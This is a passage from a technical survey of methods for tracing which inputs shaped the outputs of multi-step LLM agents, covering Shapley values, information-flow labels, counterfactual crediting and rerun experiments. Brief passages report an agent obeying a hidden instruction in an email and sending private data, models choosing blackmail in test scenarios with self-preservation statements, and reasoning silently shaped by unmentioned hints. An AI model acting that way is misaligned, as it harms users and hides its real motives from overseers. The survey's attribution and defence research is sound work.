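These sum to 1, as they should. But B makes no difference to the approval, with or without A, so the end-to-end Shapley values are 1 for A and 0 for B. RevealCancel again gives the correct values here. An analyst can catch such cases by flagging any intermediate value whose change is much smaller than the contributions that produced it.

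### Notes that contain more than the answer uses

An instruction about style can get credit the same way the irrelevant greeting did earlier, because CAGE treats the whole note as one node. Suppose a user asks the agent to write formally (x), and an order record (D) gives the purchase date. x determines the note's wording and D determines the date it contains, but step 2 reads only the date.

If the base method divides the note's credit equally between x and D, a note-level trace gives each of them half the credit for the answer. The total and the signs are right, but x should get no credit.

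This is consistent with the rule for linear steps, which applies only when each number in the chain is a value that the next step reads. A single score for the note is not such a value.

Splitting the note into tokens can fix the ranking. Credit from step 2 then goes to the date tokens, and from them to the order record. Conductance similarly guarantees that a unit inside a network gets zero if changing it does not affect the output, or if changing the inputs does not affect the unit. Under that rule, no credit would pass through the formal wording.

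Token-level scores can still credit x if the instruction changes how the agent writes the date, for example from "3 May" to "the third of May". Both scores on the path are positive because the form of these tokens depends on x, and changing them to a different date would change the answer. This happens even though step 2 treats both forms the same way. To avoid it, the analyst would need to score the form and the meaning of the date separately.

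Smaller nodes also require more computation. If the average sentence has 20 tokens, moving from sentences to tokens increases the number of nodes 20-fold and the number of pairs 400-fold. *Surrogate Fidelity* also found that single-word scores agree less well between models, so splitting a note into separate claims is probably a better compromise than scoring every token.

### Choices that change all at once

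Integrated Gradients adds up small changes, so it misses any change that happens in a single jump. Sundararajan and colleagues state that its scores sum to the total change in output only if the function is continuous. A function that stays at 0 until halfway along the path and then jumps to 1 has a gradient of zero on both sides of the jump, so its inputs would get no credit for the change of 1.

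Nguyen's mixture-of-experts experiment, described earlier, shows how large this error can be when the router is free to switch sub-networks along the path, and how much it falls when the analyst holds the router's selections fixed at those made for the real input. The table also includes results for 50 points. All figures are medians over 60 questions.

| Points on the path | Error when the router reselects | Error with selections fixed |
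|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

When the router reselected, the error was 56% at 20 points, so using more points did not steadily reduce it. Fixing the selections reduced the error on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 at 200 points. Nguyen ran the same code on a linear model and recovered the exact scores, so a bug in the integration is unlikely. Pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models also had large, erratic errors when the router reselected. Fixing the selections changed those errors substantially but did not make them consistently low.

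Jumps were not the only problem, since 17% remains. Fixing the selections also slightly changes what the scores measure, which is now how the output would change if the same sub-networks handled every input on the path.

A language model makes a choice each time it selects a token, but Nguyen did not test choices like this between the steps of a pipeline. Suppose step 1 writes "eligible" if A · B is above ½ and "not eligible" otherwise, and step 2 computes y = m · C as before. If A, B and C rise together from 0 to 1, the note changes at t = 0.71. Changing A or B slightly has no effect before or after this point, so both score zero, even though all three facts are necessary. The receipt, C, affects the output only after the note has changed, so it scores 0.29. The scores explain only 29% of the total change.

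Fixing the note at "eligible" makes the total correct, because the output then rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the receipt. But the receipt gets all the credit, and A and B still get none, as earlier when the analyst kept the original note. Fixing the router's selections did less harm, because the input could still affect the output through the selected sub-networks.

A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a combined trace is right. A wrong total is also weak evidence against a ranking, since Nguyen's rankings did well in the deletion test despite the large errors, and also beat random orderings on 78% of outputs in a test that restored tokens. Across outputs, the size of the error correlated only weakly with performance (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for restoration).

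Shapley values can handle jumps because they are calculated by comparing complete outputs, without gradients. For the refund agent, eight runs would give A, B and C ⅓ each, provided step 1 writes a new note in each run. Each extra fact doubles the number of runs.

Another option is to replace the chosen note with the probabilities of all the notes that step 1 might have written:

p(granted) = Σ over notes of p(note | A, B) · p(granted | note, C)

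These probabilities change smoothly as the model's input embeddings change, so gradients can be used again. If each step follows its rule 98% of the time, as before, removing A lowers the chance of a refund from 0.96 to 0.04. The sum is easy to calculate when there are only two possible notes. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10¹⁰⁰ different notes of 20 tokens, so the analyst has to estimate the sum from a sample of notes, which means running step 1 again.

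## Passing lists of credited sources from step to step

Combined scores can go wrong because they divide credit at every step. A simpler method has each step list the sources it used, then takes the union of the lists. In the refund agent, step 1 lists the purchase date (A) and the unopened item (B), and step 2 lists the note and the receipt (C). Replacing the note with step 1's list gives A, B and C. The receipt can't outrank the other two just because the agent checked it last. However, the final list doesn't show which sources mattered most, and its accuracy depends on each step listing the right ones.

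### Labels that mark everything

The most cautious rule is to list everything a step could have read. Security engineers use this rule in information-flow control, which attaches labels such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data and passes them on to whatever a program computes from it. If every source has its own label, the labels on an output form its list of credited sources.

*SPA* (2026) applies the rule to agents that plan their steps in advance. The output of a model call gets the label

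label(output) = label(control context) ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the call's inputs and ⊔ combines labels, which for lists of sources means taking the union. The control context covers sources that affected whether the step ran at all, even if their text does not appear in its input. The system allows a tool call only if the combined label satisfies the tool's policy.

This rule never omits a source as long as the original labels are correct, but the lists can only grow. If an agent works in a shared context and reads one new document per step, its tenth output lists ten documents, even if that output only thanks the customer. Security researchers call this label creep. It could stop an agent from issuing a refund because the agent once read an unrelated, untrusted web page. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), tracking labels through a language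 model more precisely is still an open problem.

For a single call, the cautious rule is usually right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in prompts from open-source programs, only 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output. But the error builds up over a chain. If 13% of the links at each step were spurious, independently of each other, a source five steps back would have an unbroken connection to the answer only about half of the time (0.87⁵), yet the cautious rule would always list it.

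### Dropping a label and writing the answer again

Permissive labels keep only the sources that a step needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a wrapper around a model call that works as follows:

1. Run the model on all the documents and record its answer.
2. Remove the documents with the most restrictive labels and measure how likely the same answer is without them.
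3. If the answer's perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ, accept the smaller set and try to reduce it further.
4. Run the model again on the smaller set, and return the new answer with the new label.

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token. Suppose a trusted and an untrusted web page both give the population of New York. With both pages, the typical probability is 0.80, so the perplexity is 1.25. With only the trusted page, the probability falls to 0.70 and the perplexity rises to 1.43. This rise of 0.18 is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used for agents, so the wrapper drops the untrusted label.

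The last step makes the label reliable because the returned answer comes from a run that excludes the discarded documents. If the test in steps 2 and 3 wrongly discards an important document, the answer may be worse, but its label will still be correct. The label describes this new answer and not necessarily what shaped the original one, which may have relied on the untrusted page.

Some questions also have more than one correct list. If the answer can come from either documents A, B and C together or A and D, the search should return both sets, and the application has to choose one. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with 64 synthetic questions, giving each of 14 documents its own label, so there were 16,384 possible sets. The method found exactly the right sets for 86% of the questions with both the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. When asked which documents they had used, the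 models were right for only 2% and 13% of the questions, respectively.

The other two tests labeled text only as trusted or untrusted. The table shows how often the method correctly replaced an untrusted label when a trusted one was possible, and how often its replacements dropped a label that the reference answer needed.

| Test | Model | Labels improved | Replacements that dropped a needed label |
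|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7B | 57% | 23% |
| News articles | 70B | 39% | 19% |
| Agent conversations | 7B | 85% | 6% |
| Agent conversations | 70B | 95% | 10% |

The news results are less impressive, even though the method had the reference answers and all the relevant articles were available. The agent results come from only 20 conversations in which improvement was possible, so 85% means 17 of them. This figure is an improvement over the cautious rule, although the abstract presents it as an improvement over asking the model. Asking the model improved 9 of the 20 labels with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

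Rewriting had little effect on the answers when a trusted label was possible. When the untrusted document was necessary, answers written without it scored about 0.3 lower on overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method needs only one or two extra model calls when there are two labels, but giving every source its own label can require exponentially many in the worst case. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label from improving. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) allows for permissive methods like this one but uses the cautious rule for simplicity.

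### Pruning the list without a second answer

Other methods keep the original answer and try to identify which inputs shaped it. *GIF* (2026) measures how much information small changes in an input would send to the output. In one of its examples, an address that sends nothing to the output scores zero, while last-layer attention gives it 9%.

An input with a score of zero is not always safe to drop. Xu and colleagues point out that this kind of sensitivity shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the output token. If the refund agent's decision token has a probability of 0.98, the factor is 0.02, even if the decision was based on the receipt. The two papers partly disagree about definitions, because *GIF* measures sensitivity to small changes, while Xu and colleagues ask whether the output reflects the input's content or a decision based on it.

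The Sightline tool reads the attention that each input receives and learns from labelled examples which inputs the model used. It sets its threshold so that it misses about 1% of the inputs that did reach the output. On 2,103 groups of related code repositories not seen in training, it removed 44% to 66% of the spurious links, depending on the model. It detected duplicated inputs almost perfectly, whereas deleting one copy at a time did little better than chance for some models. In an agent, it removed about half of the label creep. The 1% target is an average over calls and holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold.

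Small miss rates add up along a chain. If a source reaches the answer through ten links, and the tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each link, it loses the source 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of the time.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, uses the same kind of formula to make a much stronger claim. The theorem concerns pipelines with k stages that retrieve documents and write text. At each stage, the model may write a claim from memory and then cite a document it did not use, with probability ε. Guo assumes that these opportunities are independent and that the claims look the same as genuinely sourced ones. The theorem then states that, for some such pipeline, any attribution method has an expected error of at least

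1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

But this formula gives the probability that at least one stage goes wrong, while Guo defines error as the fraction of the attribution graph that is wrong. If each of ten stages supplies one link and ε is 10%, the expected share of wrong links is 10%, but the formula gives 65%. The two would match only if one bad stage made the whole graph wrong. The theorem does not state that condition, so the formula should not be used as a minimum error for attribution.

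### A guarantee for sources left off the list

The methods described so far list a source because a step read it or because a test indicated that it mattered. Counterfactual credit attribution, which Livni, Moran and colleagues introduced in 2024 for learning algorithms, instead defines what a source's absence from the list should mean. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies it to models that write text one token at a time.

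Suppose a model returns an output and a list of credited sources. For each source, we compare two distributions:

- the outputs when the source is present but the model does not credit it
- the outputs when the source is absent

The definition requires the two distributions to give any event probabilities within a factor of e^ε of each other, with an optional allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions must be identical, which we can call perfect crediting. A source that the model always credits passes automatically. A model can therefore satisfy the definition by crediting everything, so a useful method must also keep its lists short.

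For example, suppose again that step 2 of the refund agent follows its rule 98% of the time, and that the note reads "eligible". Without the receipt, step 2 refuses 98% of the time, so crediting is perfect only if 98% of the decisions that don't credit the receipt are refusals. The agent therefore has to credit the receipt for nearly every refund it grants, but can leave the receipt off the list when it refuses.

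### Perfect steps that make a misleading chain

Cohen and Zhang show that a chain that applies this rule at every step and takes the union of the lists can fail completely, even if every step credits perfectly. Their example has one source and two generated tokens.

Step 1 ignores the source. It writes "a" with probability p and "b" otherwise. Step 2 depends on the first token:

- After "a", with the source present, it either writes "a" and credits the source or writes "b" and credits nothing, with equal probability. Without the source, it always writes "b".
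- After "b", it always writes "a". If the source is present, it always credits it.

Both steps pass. Step 1 behaves the same with or without the source. After "a", whenever step 2 doesn't credit the source for the second token, it writes "b", just as it does without the source. After "b", step 2 always credits the source, so there is no uncredited token to compare.

The table shows the whole chain when p is 1%.

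| Output | Probability with the source | Source credited? | Probability without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5% | Yes | 0% |
| ab | 0.5% | No | 1% |
| ba | 99% | Yes | 99% |

An uncredited output is always "ab" when the source is present, but "ab" appears only 1% of the time when the source is removed. We can make this difference as large as we like by choosing a smaller p.

Crediting the source on the "b" branch removes every run on that branch from the uncredited group. The remaining runs all begin with "a", even though the source did not influence the first token. Each step's guarantee compares what follows a given beginning, but does not cover how common that beginning is among uncredited runs.

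Something similar could happen with an ordinary agent. Suppose it answers 1% of questions from the shop's own policy and searches the web for the rest, always using and crediting the same page. All the answers that don't credit the page then come from the policy. If the page disappeared, the agent would still search the web 99% of the time, so those answers are a poor guide to what it would write.

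The credit after "b" is arguably unnecessary, because step 2 writes "a" with or without the source. If the source instead changed that second token to "c", the credit would be necessary every time, and the uncredited output would still always be "ab".

Cohen and Zhang also give a general lower bound. If each step satisfies the definition with parameter ε, and δ is zero, the chain's parameter ε′ is at least

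ln(P(no credit along this path) / P(no credit overall)) − n · ε

for any uncredited output of n tokens. The first probability multiplies together each step's chance of not crediting the source, given the tokens so far. In the example it is ½, the overall probability is p/2, and the bound is −ln p, or 4.6 when p is 1%. With perfect steps, the distortion disappears if the chance of avoiding credit is the same on every path.

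The example also depends on randomness. If every step is deterministic and credits its sources perfectly, a source that never receives credit cannot have changed any step's output, so the union of the lists includes every source that affected the final answer.

A weaker guarantee holds even when the steps are random. With perfect steps, the probability of getting a particular output *and* no credit is never higher than the probability of that output without the source. For "ab", these probabilities are 0.5% and 1%. This may be enough for security, because an untrusted page cannot make any particular trusted answer more likely, although it can still affect which answers remain trusted.

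This applies to permissive labels too. With two labels and a single call, Siddiqui and colleagues' wrapper credits the untrusted documents as a group perfectly, because it generates a new answer without them whenever it drops their label. A chain of such calls can still have the branch problem.

### Why differential privacy composes

Differential privacy is stricter than counterfactual credit attribution and doesn't use credit lists. It requires the output distribution to stay almost the same when any one source is removed. Counterfactual credit attribution reduces to differential privacy when the model never credits any source.

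Differential privacy does compose. If removing a source changes each step's probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, it changes the probability of a whole n-step output by at most a factor of e^(nε). Ten steps with ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 1, or a factor of about 2.7. The comparison includes every run, whether or not it credits the source, so it avoids the distortion that can arise on one branch when credited runs are excluded on another.

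However, this guarantee prevents any single source from having much influence. In the refund agent, the receipt multiplies the chance of a refund by 49, which requires an ε of at least 3.9 if δ is zero. An agent with a much smaller ε could not base its decision on the receipt.

### Adding credit from the outside

Another approach is to leave the model alone and put a wrapper around it that works out the credit for the whole output. Cohen and Zhang prove that this can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the output. The result relies on several assumptions:

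- The wrapper can sample tokens and ask for their probabilities, but cannot look inside the model.
- It must preserve the model's output distribution exactly.
- δ is zero, so the guarantee must hold for even the rarest outputs.
- The wrapper must credit the source with a probability within ½ of the lowest possible value.
- The bound applies to the hardest models in a specially constructed family.

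Each model in this family contains a secret string of ℓ bits. The model writes random bits, and the source changes the odds of the last bit only if the first ℓ bits match the secret. Finding the secret by querying the model takes on the order of 2^ℓ attempts, or about a trillion for 40 bits. But an optimal wrapper credits the source only if the prompt matches the beginning of the secret, so anyone could use it to find the secret one bit at a time. The wrapper must therefore need exponentially many queries to the model.

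The same construction exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose the source halves the probability of one extremely rare output. A wrapper with ε = 0 can't change the text, so it has to credit the source on half of all other outputs to restore the right proportions among the uncredited ones. With a 40-bit secret, the source changes the output distribution by less than one part in a trillion but receives credit about half the time. Cohen and Zhang acknowledge that this casts doubt on the definition and leave open whether allowing a positive δ would solve the problem.

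The theorem doesn't show that ordinary pipelines are this hard to trace. A wrapper with access to the model's internals could handle this family efficiently, and the permissive-label wrapper avoids the second assumption by writing a new answer. The branch example also doesn't show how often real agents produce misleading lists. In the refund agent, a few runs with and without the receipt would show that the decision depends on it.

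## Measuring influence by running the pipeline again

Running the refund agent with and without the receipt is an end-to-end intervention. The analyst changes one piece of text, lets the pipeline regenerate everything after it, and compares how often each outcome occurs. The changed text can be an original input, such as the purchase date (A), or an intermediate output, such as the note. This approach needs no rule for passing credit through nonlinear steps because it reruns those steps. But it requires many runs if the model samples its words.

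### Total and direct effects

Rerunning both steps without input A measures its total effect on the final answer. Removing A from step 2 alone, while keeping the original note, measures only its direct effect. The analyst can also measure an indirect effect by having step 1 write the note without A, then restoring A for step 2.

Suppose each step follows its rule 98% of the time, as before. Suppose also that step 2 sometimes rechecks the date when the steps share a context. In that case, if the note reads "eligible" but the date is missing, step 2 grants the refund 70% of the time instead of 98%. The table shows how far the probability of a refund falls.

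| Effect of A | Separate calls | Shared context |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Direct | 0 | 0.27 |
| Indirect | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the shared context, the direct and indirect effects add up to more than the total effect, because a missing date and a "not eligible" note can each prevent the same refund. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives 0.65, which is the note's effect when step 2 can't see the date. An analyst who reports an indirect effect therefore has to say whether the original input was restored for the measurement.

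Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how a hint affects a model's answer indirectly, through its reasoning. They gave a distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

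The hint evidently shaped the reasoning in many small ways. But the experiment used only reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and such reasoning would probably favour that answer even if the model had never seen a hint. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the influence builds up than of its average size.

With more than two agents, one agent's action can affect the outcome through several others. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the action's total effect into a part that passes through later agents and a part that passes through the environment, and uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents.

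### Documents that help only the next search

A search agent can depend on a document that contains nothing about the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search finds a passage that identifies her as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention a party. The agent then puts her name into its next query, which finds the party, so the passage influences the answer only through that second search.

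Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested 23,322 cases on HotpotQA, each time deleting one document that the agent had read and rerunning the rest of the search. Their score combined the changes in the final answer, the quality of the next query's results and the number of turns. They compared this score with how much the document alone helped a separate model answer the question. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026.

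They also report that 36% of the documents helped the agent but not the separate model. This figure adds little, because only 3% of documents helped the separate model at all, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that two unrelated scores would have given almost the same 36%.

A further problem, which they do not discuss, is that any deletion can change the steps an agent takes, whatever the document said. Deleting a document made the final answer slightly better on average, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual answers often changed a lot in either direction. Some documents may therefore count as helpful only by chance, and deleting irrelevant text as a control would show how many.

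### Redrawing one step

An analyst can also rerun a pipeline to find out which step caused a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier variables and some randomness. At step k, the agent reads everything so far (sₖ), and the model π draws an action:

aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ)

A tool may then return a result oₖ, which becomes part of the agent's next input. When the run ends, an outcome function scores it between 0 and 1.

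The system offers five interventions:

- draw a new action from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the text that the agent reads
- switch to another model from that step onward

The analyst redraws an action, replaces a tool's result or edits the context, then lets the agent decide every later step afresh. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes. Replacing a tool's result or editing the context can test an original input, but Shah bases attribution on redrawing an action. Redrawing changes neither the inputs nor the model, so it shows how much the outcome depended on the choice the model happened to make.

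Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, writes a note and then acts on the note. The customer isn't entitled to a refund, but the agent wrongly writes "eligible" in the note and pays. When the steps are rerun, the agent makes this mistake in the note 30% of the time, regardless of how it worded the lookup, and follows the note in the last step 98% of the time.

| Step redrawn | Wrong refunds afterwards | Effect |
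|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 31% | 0.69 |
| Note | 31% | 0.69 |
| Refund | 98% | 0.02 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the note, because redrawing the lookup also redraws the note. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This step, the point of commitment, is the last one at which a new decision could still have rescued the run, and in the example it is the note.

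The rule's result depends on how many runs the analyst does. With 20 redraws of the last step, there will usually be at most one reversal, too few to exclude zero. With 1,000 redraws there will be about 20, and the rule will select the last step instead of the note. Because more data would make the answer worse here, the analyst should also set a minimum effect size.

Redrawing also misses any step that makes the same mistake every time. If the customer lied about the purchase date, the note would read "eligible" on nearly every redraw, so its measured effect would be almost zero even though the refund depended on it. The analyst would have to change the date to find this cause.

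Resampling can give a correct step a low score even when the answer depends on it. For example, a model that redoes a calculation will often get the same number. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact had less influence under resampling than sentences about planning or uncertainty.

### Steps that fail only together

Now suppose that the agent pays wrongly only if the note is wrong and a later check misses the error, and that each goes wrong 30% of the time on a redraw. The probability of a wrong refund depends on which of the two mistakes the analyst keeps:

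- neither: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- one: 0.30
- both: 1

Keeping both mistakes instead of redrawing them therefore raises the probability by 0.91. If the analyst measures each step by redrawing it while keeping the other mistake, each has an effect of 0.70, and the two effects sum to 1.40. If the other step is redrawn too, each has an effect of only 0.21. The Shapley value averages the two cases and gives each step (0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455, so the scores sum to 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would identify only the check.

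Shah tested the method on a synthetic model with this structure and a third step that had no effect. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they summed to 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91. In a second synthetic model, only the middle of three steps mattered, and redrawing steps individually identified it.

These two tests are the paper's only quantitative validation. They show that the estimators work when a small program supplies the probabilities, but not how well the method finds errors in real agent runs. Shah contrasts the method with language models that read a transcript and name the faulty step, citing an accuracy of about 14% for such models on the Who&When benchmark. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) has since reported 45% to 47%. Causal Agent Replay has no Who&When result.

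Estimating Shapley values this way also takes many runs. With ten steps, 50 random orders and 20 runs for each set of steps, the analyst needs about 10,000 runs. DeepSHAP and the semantic game described earlier avoid these reruns, but they rely on assumptions about how credit passes between steps.

The estimate also requires keeping a later step's original text after an earlier step has changed. For example, the check might still read "the note is right to approve this" when the new note reads "not eligible". The agent would never have produced that combination, so its next action may reveal little about the original run.

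### Choosing the replacement text

Other methods write a replacement for a step instead of redrawing it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) inserts a reasoning step that contradicts the original, regenerates the later steps and checks whether the answer changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for replacements that turn a failed run into a successful one.

The result can depend on where the replacement text came from. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by people or taken from another context mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail completely. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the model's own sentences had no effect on its next few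 words, compared with 25% to 28% of the others.

An artificial edit can make a step look less important than it was, because the model may ignore text that doesn't fit. In the refund example, the analyst should replace the note with another that step 1 might have produced.

Deleted content can also come back. If the analyst removes the purchase date from the note, the agent may look at the order again and write the date in its next sentence. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to redraw a sentence before its content stops returning, then compare outcomes using only the runs in which it never returned. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on blackmail, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

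Selecting runs this way may exaggerate the second result. A run that never mentions a plan for blackmail is less likely to end in blackmail for many reasons, and removing one planning sentence is only one of them.

### Following the likelihood of an action

Qian and colleagues avoid regeneration altogether. They take a finished run and ask when the agent's final action became likely. Their method reveals the history one component at a time, where a component is a single message, thought, tool call or tool result. After each one, it computes the log-probability of the recorded action. The score of component Cᵢ is the gain when it arrives:

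gᵢ = log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

This requires one forward pass per component, and the gains add up to the total change from the first component to the last. But each gain depends on what the model has already read. Suppose the probability of a refund stays at 0.02 until the model has read A, B and the receipt (C), then rises to 0.90, and reaches 0.98 after the note. If the model reads them in that order, A and B score 0, the receipt scores 3.81 and the note scores 0.09. If it reads the receipt first and B third, B scores 3.81 and the receipt scores 0.

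When several facts are all necessary, this method assigns all the credit to the last one to arrive. When two facts duplicate each other, it credits the first. It uses only the order that occurred, whereas Shapley values would average over all possible orders. This makes it useful for finding which event changed the decision, but poor for dividing responsibility among the inputs.

The note scores low because the model could already predict the refund from the facts. If the model needed the note to work out the decision, the note would absorb most of the credit, as usually happens.

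The second stage scores the sentences within the highest-scoring components, using the context up to and including that component. It adds two measures for each sentence s. The first is how much the action's log-probability falls without s, and the second is how the log-probability given s alone compares with the log-probability given the full context. The full-context term cancels in the sum, leaving

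score(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context without s)

A sentence ranks high if it supports the action by itself, if the remaining text doesn't, or both.

Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs by Llama 3.1 70B. They designed seven of the cases and took the eighth from an existing benchmark. In one, the agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction and sends private data to a stranger. The first stage ranked the email highest, and the second identified the instruction. In another, an agent told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair, and the method pointed to a message in which the user had said that an expensive laptop paid for itself.

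Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out ablation and ContextCite. This gap is probably a difference of only two components out of 16. The test covers only the second stage. It measures agreement with human judgment, so it does not show that changing the sentences would have changed the action.

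### How many runs it takes

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Removing A from the refund agent changes the outcome so often that five runs with A and five without would usually be enough. Smaller effects need far more runs. If an outcome occurs about half the time, 100 runs in each condition measure the difference to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 770 in each. Testing 50 inputs separately with 100 runs each takes 5,000 runs, whereas leave-one-out ablation with the text held fixed takes about 50 forward passes.

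An agent may also do better on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restores a failed run to a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. The placebo is the same procedure with the agent's original action kept, and the score is the difference between the two success rates.

Their 62 test runs were failures that the agents tended to repeat. But when the researchers restarted these runs at random steps with the original action as a placebo, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, the researchers would have credited these successes to the replacement action. Replacements proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

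Five runs are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures to within about 10 points, but not to judge a single failure. In one example, replacing a faulty email that an agent had sent to the customer led to success in five out of five runs, and the placebo succeeded in one out of five. Another model proposed changing a refund one step earlier. That change never succeeded, although the placebo at that step succeeded three times. The difference between the two placebos could easily be chance.

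Turning off random sampling only partly solves the problem. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting that should always choose the most likely token, while a local model with a fixed seed can repeat a run exactly. Even when runs are exactly repeatable, they can diverge after an edit. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen action from the list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the original and edited runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between the pages they reached was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the runs diverge, an analyst can compare how they ended but can't usefully match them step by step.

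### Using the same random numbers

One way to reduce noise is to give both runs the same luck. A model can sample a token by adding a random number uᵥ to the log-probability of every token v in its vocabulary and choosing the largest total:

next token = the v with the largest log pᵥ + uᵥ

If the uᵥ come from a standard Gumbel distribution, each token comes up with its correct probability. Two runs that share these numbers choose the same token unless the edit has changed the probabilities enough. For outcomes Y and Y′, the variance of the difference is

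Var(Y − Y′) = Var(Y) + Var(Y′) − 2 · Cov(Y, Y′)

so the estimate becomes more precise when shared numbers make the outcomes rise and fall together. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used this to compare models on benchmarks and needed up to 75% fewer samples.

The saving is likely to be smaller for long agent runs. Each random number is tied to a position in the text, so if the new note is one token longer, every later token shifts by one position and gets a different number. The runs then behave much like independent ones. Shah considers shared random numbers necessary for isolating a step's direct effect, but leaves them to future work because the numbers are hard to match across diverging texts.

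Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an easier case. Their agent turns a request into a short, structured configuration for a mobile network, so little text can diverge. They replayed each run with an edited request, using the same random numbers for the model and an estimate of the random conditions in the network. Over 100 tests, the predicted data speeds had a peak correlation of 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 when they reran the real system with new randomness.

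That comparison favours shared randomness because the researchers defined the true result as a rerun under the original conditions. This is the right standard for determining what would have happened on that occasion, but an analyst who wants to know what the agent usually does should average over fresh runs.

### Checking a composed trace

An analyst can check a composed trace by rerunning the pipeline if they have the same model, its full prompt and a way to restore the tools to their earlier state. The simplest check is to remove an input with a high rank in the trace, rerun the pipeline several times, and then do the same with a low-ranked input of similar length. If the trace is right, removing the high-ranked input should usually change the outcome more often.

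If removing a high-ranked input doesn't change the answer, the trace may still be right. The agent may have found the same fact elsewhere on the second run, so the analyst should remove both copies before drawing a conclusion. A large change after removing a low-ranked input is stronger evidence against the trace, provided that removing irrelevant text has little effect.

Nguyen's rule that a test should match the question applies here too. Reruns where the note's wording changes can test a trace of the refund decision if the analyst counts only whether the agent paid, but they can't test a trace of the exact wording. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* criticises resampling for being less local in this sense and for the amount of computation it needs.

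Tools with side effects make it hard to run a pipeline again. An agent can't pay a real refund 100 times to measure the effect of a receipt. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real ones out of scope. Canale and Soulis built a simulated shop in which they can replay every recorded action, and they check that each tool result matches the original exactly before changing anything. Most companies would have to build their own simulation, and effects measured in it would apply to the real pipeline only if the simulated tools respond as the real ones would.

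Often only the transcript is left because the provider has withdrawn the model, the system prompt is missing or the database has changed. The analyst can still score the recorded text with another model, as Tokengeist does, or track the likelihood of an action, as Qian and colleagues do. Methods like that of Luo and colleagues can suggest which step went wrong, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they would still need to correct the step and rerun the agent to show that the attribution leads to a repair.

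Running a different model on the same inputs is a weaker substitute because it shows what that model's pipeline depends on, which may differ from what the original depends on. The different model can reuse a recorded tool result only as long as it makes the same call as the original agent, and the open models in the Tokengeist experiment often did not.

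## How traces are tested and what the tests show

Rerunning a pipeline is the most direct way to check a trace, but it takes many runs, and the analyst must be able to restore the pipeline's tools to an earlier state. CAGE, FlashTrace and Tokengeist used less demanding tests, which measure different things.

| Test | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | How much less likely the recorded text becomes without the high-scoring inputs | What the pipeline would have written without them |
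| Recovery | Whether evidence that researchers know to be relevant ranks high | Whether the model used that evidence |
| Annotated graph | Whether the trace matches a reader's account of where the information came from | Whether the output depended on those sources |
| Synthetic system | Whether the method finds a cause that researchers built in | Whether the method works on a real agent |

### Calculating a deletion score

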